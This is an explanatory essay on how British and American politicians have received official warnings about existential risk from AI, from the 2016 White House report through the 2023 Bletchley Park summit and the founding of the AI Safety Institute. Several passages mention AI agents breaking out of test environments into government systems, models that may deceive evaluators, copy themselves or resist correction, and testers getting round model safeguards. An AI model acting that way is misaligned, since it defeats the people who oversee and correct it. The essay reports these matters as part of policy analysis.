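# How politicians have received government warnings about existential risk from AI, from the UK's AI Safety Institute onward

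## The terms, the institutions and how to judge political reception

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests the most advanced artificial intelligence systems for dangerous abilities and advises ministers on the results. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same year his government said publicly that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. Labour won the general election of July 2024, kept the institute and changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. In November 2026 the institute gave Andy Burnham, a Labour prime minister, a warning that people might lose control of AI, which he read out to a committee of MPs. The Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In it, Burnham also credits Sunak with setting up the institute.

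A government can keep an institute because it costs little or is good at catching hackers, while caring very little about the fears that led someone else to found it. This history therefore doesn't by itself show that the parties agree about extreme AI risk. To judge whether they do, we need to define some terms and decide what would count as evidence.

### The vocabulary of extreme risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in 2002 and applied it to any cause, including asteroids and engineered diseases.

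Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The British government adopted the term in 2023, and models at the frontier that year are now far behind it. A chess program is not frontier AI, however well it plays, because it serves only one purpose. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by its ability to serve many purposes.

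Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Since September 2026 the word has had a second, official meaning in the US government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal use. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows its definition from the existing American statute on artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. This definition includes spam filters. The older meaning is still used, for example by Senator Bernie Sanders when he calls for a ban on superintelligence. An American official who uses the word after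 September 2026 may therefore not be expressing any view about extreme risk.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, direct or stop an AI system. It varies in severity. The Commons committee reports that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, have already broken out of test environments and got into government systems. People could recover from those incidents. The larger warnings concern a loss of control that spreads and that nobody can reverse.

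Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, is AI building more capable AI without any human involvement. People also use the phrase loosely for companies using AI to help build their next models, which already happens. In its letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute (2026) reported this assisted kind as a fact, with evidence that it speeds up development, but called it highly uncertain whether the strict kind would follow. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham says that systems could build themselves "without human control", which differs from the strict sense because people can take no part in a process and still be able to stop it.

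Together, the terms form an argument in which AI begins to build better AI, its abilities increasingly exceed those of its makers, people can no longer correct it, and the result is extinction or something comparably bad. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the middle of this argument. Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement. But each step needs its own support, and a politician can accept one without the next. The passages Burnham read aloud from the institute's letter warn of AI advancing faster than people's ability to control it, "with potentially significant consequences for harm", but do not mention extinction. So not every warning about control is a statement about existential risk, though the two are plainly related.

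### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a state body that examines advanced models and tells the government what those models can do. A developer usually gives the institute's staff access to a new model, often before release. The staff then try to make it do dangerous things, such as finding a way into a computer network, and to get round the safeguards meant to prevent this. They pass what they find to the developer, publish some of it and brief ministers.

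Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. They also count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and note that several of these bodies use Inspect, the free testing software that AISI wrote. AISI also does work closer to ordinary research, such as comparing the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the leading closed models. It found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI has also run large experiments on how well AI systems persuade people.

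AISI is not a regulator. It cannot block a release or order a company to hand over a model. The Commons committee says voluntary cooperation leaves open whether the institute sees new models before release, whether companies disclose incidents, and what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. AISI can also lose access for reasons unrelated to the companies' willingness to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI's access resumed after 17 days, and British ministers had no legal power to demand it sooner.

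One argument for the voluntary arrangement is that companies may show more to researchers than to an inspector who could fine them. The committee says that cooperation made AISI's work possible, but complains that the arrangement gives no guarantees.

### A body without its own Act

AISI also lacks a statutory footing, meaning that no Act of Parliament establishes it or sets its powers. It began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no separate legal existence. The prime minister decides how to divide work among departments, and ministers can rename, move, merge or close a body like AISI by administrative decision. They would need Parliament's approval to abolish a body established in law, such as the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts and was given a statutory footing in 2011.

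The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records Burnham's announcement on 22 July 2026 that the science department's functions would go to other departments and that responsibility for AISI would pass to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The announcement took up one sentence of a long list that also covered pensions administration and the government car service. In October, the institute's website still described it as a directorate of the old department.

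People often ask for AISI to be given legal existence and legal powers together, but Parliament could grant either without the other. It could protect AISI from closure without giving it a right to see models, or give a minister the right to demand models while leaving the institute unprotected.

### Five ways of presenting the same technology

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, causes and remedies stand out more than others. For example, American opponents of the federal estate tax began calling it the "death tax", which drew attention to grieving families and away from large fortunes.

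Governments have framed AI in at least five ways. The sentences in the table are invented.

| Framing | What a minister might say | The remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | "If we build machines we cannot switch off, there may be no second attempt." | Limits on development, international agreement |
| Safety | "Nobody flies in an aircraft that no one has tested, and AI should be no different." | Testing and standards |
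| National security | "Hostile states will turn these systems on our power grid, and we must be ready." | Intelligence work, cyber defence |
| Present harms | "A computer stopped this woman's benefits and no official could tell her why." | Rights, redress, rules for particular uses |
| Economic opportunity | "The country that adopts AI first will have the best jobs, and it will be ours." | Investment, light regulation |

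"Safety" is the broadest of these terms. A minister who fears extinction and a minister who fears faulty chatbots can both sign a statement about AI safety. This helps summits reach agreement, but it makes it hard to tell what the signatories believe.

Government documents mix these framings. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) joins cyber defence to American leadership in its opening sentence. Burnham's statement of November 2026 contains a warning about control, a promise of better healthcare and growth, and a response to a cyber-attack on the benefits department. It also cites a single figure of £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so readers cannot tell how much the government is spending on loss of control. Because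 the framings are mixed, the remedy a government attaches to its words is usually a better guide to its priorities than the words.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the more specific idea of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In securitisation, someone in authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, and uses this to justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it. In March 2020 British ministers presented the coronavirus as an emergency of this kind, and the House of Commons took the Coronavirus Act through all its stages in one day. In May 2019 the Commons had declared a climate emergency, but the stricter emissions target that followed went through as ordinary legislation.

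These writers use "existential threat" to mean a threat to the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect, such as a state or a national language, and not specifically human extinction. Adding "Security" to an AI institute's name is not securitisation in their sense, because no exceptional measure came with it.

The term "valence issue" comes from the study of elections. In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), Donald Stokes objected to models that place parties along a line and have each voter choose the nearest. These models don't fit issues on which voters all want the same thing. No party campaigns for corruption or longer hospital waiting lists, so parties compete over who can best deliver what everyone wants. Stokes called these valence issues and contrasted them with position issues, such as whether Britain should leave the European Union, where people want different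 things.

AI can be a valence issue or a position issue, depending on how specific the question is. "AI should be safe" is clearly a valence issue. The Commons committee lists the lack of a state power to halt a company's model among the gaps in British law. Whether the state should have that power is a position issue, because somebody has to bear the cost. Politicians' agreement that AI should be safe is therefore weak evidence that they would support the power.

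### What counts as evidence

Concern about extreme AI risk would be partisan if one party's leaders, legislators and voters took it up while the rival party's rejected it. It would be cross-party if substantial numbers on both sides backed the same measures for similar reasons. It could also be neither, if each party is divided internally or too few people care enough to take a side. Politicians may also divide in ways their voters do not.

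Some of the evidence comes from how politicians treat the institutions. A body's name is the easiest thing to change, and a new one means little unless the remit, the list of what the body is supposed to work on, changes too. Budget and staff are harder to fake. ABC News reports in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that AISI's American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. A body's place in government is ambiguous evidence. Moving AISI to the Cabinet Office brought it closer to the prime minister, which may mean that Burnham took its warnings seriously, but the same reorganisation also put a new AI taskforce at the centre of government to pursue growth. Granting legal powers is the strongest sign, because it takes parliamentary time, provokes the companies and binds the next government.

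A manifesto shows what a party was willing to promise before an election. A recorded vote shows which members publicly backed a measure, but party managers often decide how members vote, and many proposals on AI never reach a vote. *Guardrails for growth* comes from a committee of seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat MPs. It is good evidence that some members of three parties can work together on the subject, though it is weak evidence of what their leaders would do. Leaders usually risk little by making a statement, so their statements are also weak evidence unless they praise an opponent or contradict an ally. Surveys of voters are useful here only if they break the answers down by party, and even then people who tell a pollster that AI worries them may not vote on that basis.

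This list does not include an institute's survival as a separate test, because survival does not show that politicians agree about existential risk. Joe Biden's administration founded the US AI Safety Institute. Under Donald Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by November 2026, according to ABC News, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The institute has survived under Trump even though he wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

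Governments have had other reasons to keep the British institute. It finds security flaws, attracts skilled people whom the civil service would otherwise struggle to hire, and gives Britain some standing in a field that American and Chinese companies dominate. A minister could value all of that and still think talk of extinction absurd. Burnham's thanks to Sunak are better evidence of political reception than the institute's existence, since praising a rival carries some political risk for a party leader, but Burnham was thanking Sunak for a testing institute and not for a view about extinction.

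## 2016 to September 2023: extinction risk enters government language

The testing institute that Burnham thanked Sunak for grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government created in April 2023, mainly to help Britain build and use AI. By September the taskforce was studying the dangers of the most capable models. In 2016, the Obama administration had already considered the worst of those dangers and decided that they should have little effect on policy.

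### Washington in 2016, London in 2021

On 12 October 2016 Barack Obama's administration released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A committee of federal officials described a future in which machines design ever better machines until people are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The committee did not call this impossible, but concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted that conclusion the same day.

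The committee argued that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. It also argued that the right policies for the near to medium term would be almost exactly the same whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. In either case, it recommended that the government deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on the longer term.

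The second step depends heavily on the first. If general AI might be only a few years away, a government that believed the fears would want measures that nobody would propose on privacy grounds, such as inspecting models before release or limiting how powerful they may become. The committee acknowledged in a footnote that expert estimates of when general AI would arrive ranged from 2030 to centuries from now.

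The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that had worked for years on the risks of superintelligence, was nonetheless pleased. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" because a government had acknowledged the subject and recommended research on it. It also quoted an interview with *Wired* in which Obama saw some prudence in watching for signs of general intelligence, but expected that "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

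The administration had asked for public comments, and some of those that MIRI reproduced were scornful. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs. The US Chamber of Commerce's respondent thought that people who feared rogue AI misunderstood what AI is. Researchers, think tanks and business lobbies disagreed with one another, but there was no sign of a split between Democrats and Republicans.

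In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, the UK's Conservative government under Boris Johnson said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A "non-aligned" system pursues goals other than the ones people want it to. The statement appears near the end of a long document about growth, skills and investment, and the next paragraph covers risks "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure.

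The last two of ten commitments on governance were that officials would coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI risks, and would work with the security services and leading researchers to understand how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Neither commitment created a new body or a rule for companies. Although the British government had called the risk serious and the American government had told policymakers to set it largely aside, in practice both proposed to study it.

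### March and April 2023: a box in a white paper and £100 million

The strategy promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022. The UK government published it, as *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. That same week, newspapers were reporting an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that asked laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models for six months. In the white paper, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. She planned no pause, no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law.

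Extreme risk appears in a box about how ministers would track dangers that no single regulator covered. A central team would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence and the use of AI in biological threats. The same box warns that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. Donelan's foreword mentions physical harm, national security and mental health, but not extinction.

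This risk was hard to fit into that system. The UK government wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so a chatbot summarising an article would face lighter rules than the same chatbot giving medical advice. That approach is sensible for most purposes, but people who fear loss of control worry about what a model can do, whatever its owner intends. The medicines regulator has no obvious reason to examine a general-purpose model that nobody has sold to a hospital. The central team was supposed to spot such gaps and suggest how to fill them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a response in which a researcher called the mention of existential risk encouraging and offered to advise on the work.

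On 24 April 2023, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, trained on huge amounts of data, that underlie products such as ChatGPT. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Covid vaccines, and had it report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Its first purpose was to give Britain "sovereign" capability, so that the country would not depend entirely on foreign companies for an important technology. The £100 million was for computing infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months.

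Donelan also said in the announcement that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in "the safety and reliability of such systems", because the public and businesses would then have the confidence to adopt them. She was describing product safety, and nothing in the announcement suggests that ministers were setting up a body to find out whether AI might kill everyone.

### May 2023: the companies come to Downing Street

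Some officials were already more alarmed than their ministers. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor who had advised Downing Street and the White House, told *The Times* in mid-May that the government was keeping to a light-touch approach despite civil servants' warnings that AI could create an existential threat. LBC reported his comments in *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023). His account is second-hand and he wanted stricter rules, but it fits with the government's decision to include the box in the white paper.

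On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" among the topics discussed, along with voluntary safety measures and international cooperation. This was far more prominent than a box deep inside a white paper. But the wording commits nobody to very much, since people can discuss a threat without agreeing that it is real, and the rest of the statement is positive about public services and scientific breakthroughs. The executives agreed to work with the Taskforce, which was now also described as advancing approaches to AI safety that would inform international ones.

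Sunak has since treated the meeting as a turning point. In a *New York Times* article that The Star in Malaysia ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalled the executives telling him that progress was speeding up and would have serious consequences for the state, employment and national security. He said the speed was "surprising even to them". The article traces the institute's origin to this meeting, which is a slight oversimplification because the Taskforce was already a month old. Sunak was also recalling events three years later, as the institute's proud founder, and his account concerns speed and national security more than extinction.

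Six days after the meeting, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. The New Statesman (2023) counted more than 350 signatories the next day and contrasted their warning with the government's light-touch approach to regulation. It also doubted that this approach would win Britain much business, since companies might find it cheaper to follow the European Union's stricter rules everywhere. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, published by the American foreign-policy think tank CSIS, credits the statement and the weight of its signatories with getting the attention of leaders around the world.

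The statement made the subject respectable for politicians, who could now cite the people building the technology and some of its most eminent researchers. But it contained no argument and no proposal for a particular law, so a minister could agree with all of it without changing policy.

### June to September 2023: a new chair and a new name

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the government's agency for high-risk research, had been advising the prime minister and the technology secretary on the Taskforce since April. In an early June interview reported by Fox News, he warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", and mentioned cyber and biological weapons. He also said that building something more intelligent than humans without knowing how to control it would create "all sorts of risks", and that this should be very high on policymakers' agendas.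 These are separate dangers, and the two-year warning is much more plausible for weapons than for loss of control.

Sunak was on his way to Washington that week to see President Biden, and used the trip to announce that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. According to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), he also wanted Britain to be the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation, and perhaps the seat of a global regulator. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, told the industry on 12 June that this was "a moment of huge opportunity" and that Britain had to act quickly to remain one of the world's technology capitals. A prime minister looking for a role for Britain after Brexit had good reason to take up AI safety even if he thought extinction a remote possibility. His concern may still have been sincere,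 but the summit is poor evidence of how worried he was.

On 18 June the UK government announced its choice of chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In April, eleven days before the government announced the Taskforce, he had published an essay in the *Financial Times*, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. By "God-like AI" he meant superintelligence that could learn and develop by itself and transform the world around it. He argued that a few companies were racing towards it with little democratic oversight, that it might destroy humanity or make it obsolete, and that governments should step in. Sunak's government therefore knew his views when it appointed him.

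Unlike the April announcement, the announcement of Hogarth's appointment did not mention "sovereign" capability or the public-service pilots, though it still included a line about building British capabilities. It said the Taskforce's key focus for the coming months would be safety research ahead of the summit, and that AI companies had promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. Hogarth described AI safety as a field that had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". The budget was still £100 million.

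Hogarth also had to give up investments in companies that built foundation models. He had been an early backer of Anthropic, and The Star reports that he sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for a valuation of $900 billion.

It is hard to say exactly who turned the Taskforce from capability towards risk. Hogarth can't have started the shift, because the joint statement of 24 May gave the Taskforce its international safety role more than three weeks before his appointment. Clifford probably mattered, but he was already advising in April, when the plan was still to spend the money on infrastructure and procurement. Civil servants had been raising the worst risks for some time. The difference in May seems to have been that Sunak himself took an interest after hearing from the three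 executives. He could act at once because the Taskforce answered to him and no Act of Parliament fixed its purpose, so he could change what it did by choosing a chair.

James W. Phillips, a former science adviser in Downing Street, wanted the Taskforce to go much further. He argued in *The Spectator* that it should press for physical security around advanced models, including "kill switches", and that the government could promote a cap on the computing power used to train them. Sunak's government proposed no such limits on development.

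In August the government listed AI in its National Risk Register, the public catalogue of dangers to the country. Gill and Shepley (2023), in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, note that it appears there as a chronic risk, a continuing pressure rather than a sudden emergency. In September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and this time the new name followed a change in its work. Hogarth's first progress report, published that month, described a team to evaluate risks from frontier AI. The Taskforce's new advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had signed the extinction statement, and Anne Keast-Butler, the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In November Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

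### Labour wants a licence

Lucy Powell, Labour's digital policy spokesperson, made the party's most specific proposal in the first week of June. She told *The Guardian* that companies should need a licence to build large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, much as the state licenses medicines and nuclear power. Fox News quotes her calling for "an active, interventionist government approach, rather than a laissez-faire one".

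She was mostly concerned about present harms, naming bias, discrimination and surveillance, and she also feared disruption to jobs on the scale of the deindustrialisation of the 1970s and 1980s. Someone afraid of extinction might also want licensing, because it gives the state a say before a model is built. Altman had told American senators in May that the most powerful models should be licensed. Labour wanted legal control over development, while Sunak's side relied on voluntary cooperation even though it was the one talking about existential threats.

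It is unclear how firmly Labour wanted licensing. The Spectator's *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023) describes Powell's appearance on BBC radio, where Sarah Montague asked why a party so worried about AI had said so little about it before. Asked how licensing would work, Powell replied, "I don't have all the answers to that regulatory framework", and said she would bring together a group to draw up the guard rails. The columnist thought this typical of an opposition that promised to do everything better without explaining how, but added that most MPs of any party seemed to have no idea about AI either.

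Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, spoke at London Tech Week the day after Sunak. He said that the country was "nowhere near where we need to be on the question of regulation", The Independent reported, and that a "quite staggering" proportion of jobs could be affected. Tech Monitor adds that he wanted faster regulation, based on an Act of Parliament. City A.M.'s *What we learned from Keir Starmer on AI* called him "light on threats of existential wipeout". According to LBC's preview of the speech, *Put ‘public good’ at heart of AI and new tech* (2023), he worried that AI would widen inequality and leave some communities poorer, and planned to ask whether Sunak was doing enough to make Britain a world leader in the technology.

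Powell complained that Sunak had come to AI "quite late in the day", and Starmer that he regulated it too lightly. Neither attacked him for taking extreme risk seriously. Parties compete this way over valence issues, where each accepts the goal and says the other is bad at reaching it. But Labour's leaders had barely mentioned extinction, so their criticism does not show that they agreed with Sunak about it. They would have gained little by opposing his interest in the subject, because it had so far cost £100 million, most of which he had first promised for other things, and had placed no duty on any company. The government brought no bill on frontier AI before the Commons in these months, so no MP had to vote on whether the risk justified a law.

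## Autumn 2023: the Bletchley Park summit and its critics

Sunak's summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English country house where Alan Turing and others broke German codes during the Second World War. About 100 people attended, including ministers, researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies. Sunak's government published its evidence on extreme risk the week before and launched the AI Safety Institute on the second day. The summit's critics came from trade unions, the Conservative Party, AI companies and universities, and they often made the same complaints.

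### What the government claimed

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. It set out the results in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, with a note that the paper is not a statement of policy. The office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if people misused it, failed to control it or gave it the wrong goals. It added that many experts considered this highly unlikely.

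That claim is weak, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in a million can both accept it. The office gave no probability of its own. It was more specific about what would have to go wrong. An AI system would need some control over something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and would have to defeat people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. The system might not have to seize that control, because people could hand over critical services one by one until they depended on AI they did not understand. The experts disagreed about whether developers could build a reliable off switch, and their estimates of when AI would match human abilities ranged from 2025 to never.

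The office also wrote five scenarios for 2030, only one of which raises existential risk. In that scenario, a company sells what it calls artificial general intelligence. The service passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is hiding something from them. The other four concern the misuse of freely available AI agents, job losses, a wave of AI-assisted crime, and AI that disappoints its investors. The main document of the set, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, called a loss of trust in AI "the overarching risk" because it would deny people the technology's benefits.

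Sunak presented this evidence at the Royal Society on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he discussed chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud before turning to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of AI completely. He quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, then told the public that this was not a risk to be "losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders had to act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious and because many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of them.

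Sunak proposed modest action compared with the danger he described. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, the government would learn to test models itself. Testing before legislating is reasonable if the danger is some years off and the tests will reveal it in time, but Sunak did not argue that either condition held.

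On the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a legally non-binding joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The United States and China both signed, as did India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Ukraine. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear. The closest phrase is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means AI doing things its makers did not want. A catastrophe can kill a great many people without threatening humanity's survival, so a government could sign the Declaration without accepting the sentence that Sunak had quoted the week before.

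People spoke more freely in the discussions. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session on loss of control. The participants thought that current models posed no existential risk, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries that officials prepared with the session chairs. They found it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escaped human control. They also thought that governments might need to restrict frontier development, with "potentially even a pause" in some parts of it. Donelan's white paper that March had included no plans for such restrictions, and her government published the summaries as host of the summit, not as its own policy.

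### Why the agenda was so narrow

Officials had decided beforehand to leave most of AI's problems off the agenda. In the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), they limited it to loss of control and to misuse, such as help with biological or cyber-attacks. They wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but they thought national governments and existing international bodies were best placed to deal with these problems, and that the summit should not duplicate those bodies' work. These bodies included the Hiroshima Process, talks on AI that the G7 group of rich democracies had begun that May under Japan's presidency.

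This reason has some merit. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia and Kenya, that belonged to neither the G7 nor the other main international groups working on AI. The summit included them in a discussion they would otherwise have missed. But most of the nine also had no seat in the existing bodies, which weakens the case for leaving bias and job losses to those bodies. Some Europeans doubted that the summit was necessary. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* quotes an EU official who thought the G7 talks had covered the subject well, found the field "a bit of a crowded space", and concluded, "why not?"

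The government made some concessions. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told PoliticsHome that the original plan focused heavily on existential risk and biosecurity. Ministers added subjects such as the effect of misinformation on democracy over the summer, as they heard people's reactions. One of the eight sessions at Bletchley dealt with AI's integration into society. Its participants used "existential" in a sense unrelated to extinction, concluding that known risks were already "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

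### The founding of the institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in his Royal Society speech and launched it on 2 November. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Donelan gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

The new body was Hogarth's Taskforce, renamed and set up to last longer. Hogarth stayed as chair, and his researchers became its first staff. The science department kept the Taskforce's original tasks of finding uses for AI in public services and building up British capability. This completed the Taskforce's change of purpose, which had begun in May.

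Donelan expected the staff to begin with four kinds of test. They would test how much a model could help someone plan a cyber-attack or make a weapon, and how easily people could get round its safeguards. They would look for harm to society, such as biased answers, manipulation and threats to privacy. They would also assess the risk of losing control of a model by checking whether it could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene. They might also track whether people could use AI systems to build more powerful ones. The institute's remit therefore covered both the extreme risks and many of the present harms that critics accused the government of neglecting.

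Donelan promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. She presented the plan to Parliament as a command paper, a document that ministers can publish without a vote. The institute would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for any release. Companies had little reason to oppose such a body, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services welcomed it in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The German government said it was "interestedly taking notice".

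A smaller group of governments and companies agreed that afternoon to cooperate on testing. In the UK government's *AISS statement on safety testing*, the governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test the frontier models developed in their own countries. Most of those models came from the United States, which had announced its own AI safety institute the day before.

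### Extreme risk and present harms

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The letter's main passages appear in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The organisers were the campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online. They complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks, while people were already being fired by algorithms or treated unfairly over loans because of their postcode.

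Much of the support for the letter came from the left. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* names Unite and Unison, two large unions affiliated to the Labour Party, along with Amnesty International and Liberty. But it also names Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and two people who had advised the government. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had been interim chair of the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

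Others made the same complaint without signing the letter. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee, told PoliticsHome that work on frontier risks should not detract from bias and misinformation at home. He asked the government to publish an analysis of the gaps in existing regulation. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI objected to the attention going to "a small basket of speculative risks". Gina Neff, who ran a technology research centre at Cambridge, told the same audience as Brooks that the summit would ignore who stood to gain from AI.

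Global Counsel, a public affairs firm, reported that political, business and academic figures in Britain and elsewhere were highly critical of putting existential risk above near-term problems. PoliticsHome's account of this survey of opinion does not include the sample size, how the firm chose the people or what it asked them. The finding therefore suggests that the complaint was common among people who follow AI policy, but does not show how common.

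The most prominent critic was Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, who spoke at the US embassy in London on the first day of the summit and went to Bletchley on the second. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she said that cyber-attacks and bioweapons made with AI "could endanger the very existence of humanity" and demanded global action. She did not mention loss of control. She also described an old man whose health plan drops him because of a faulty algorithm and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and asked whether these harms were not existential for them. She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

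Harris changed the meaning of "existential" halfway through her argument. An injustice can ruin a man's life without affecting whether humanity survives, so her examples do not show that the two kinds of risk are equally large or need the same remedy. She did have a fair point about priorities, because such injustices were already happening.

The reaction to her speech did not follow party lines. *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023), a column in the conservative magazine The Spectator Australia, dismissed it as "14 minutes of waffle" on what the column called the most important issue facing humanity. The day after the speech, Harris praised Sunak for showing "great leadership", although she was a Democrat and he was a Conservative (*Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*, 2023).

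British officials replied to the critics that other forums were dealing with present harms. The Government Office for Science had already conceded part of the argument in a paper, where its scientists wrote that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". They thought that measures against today's harms would also be good preparation for some of the later ones.

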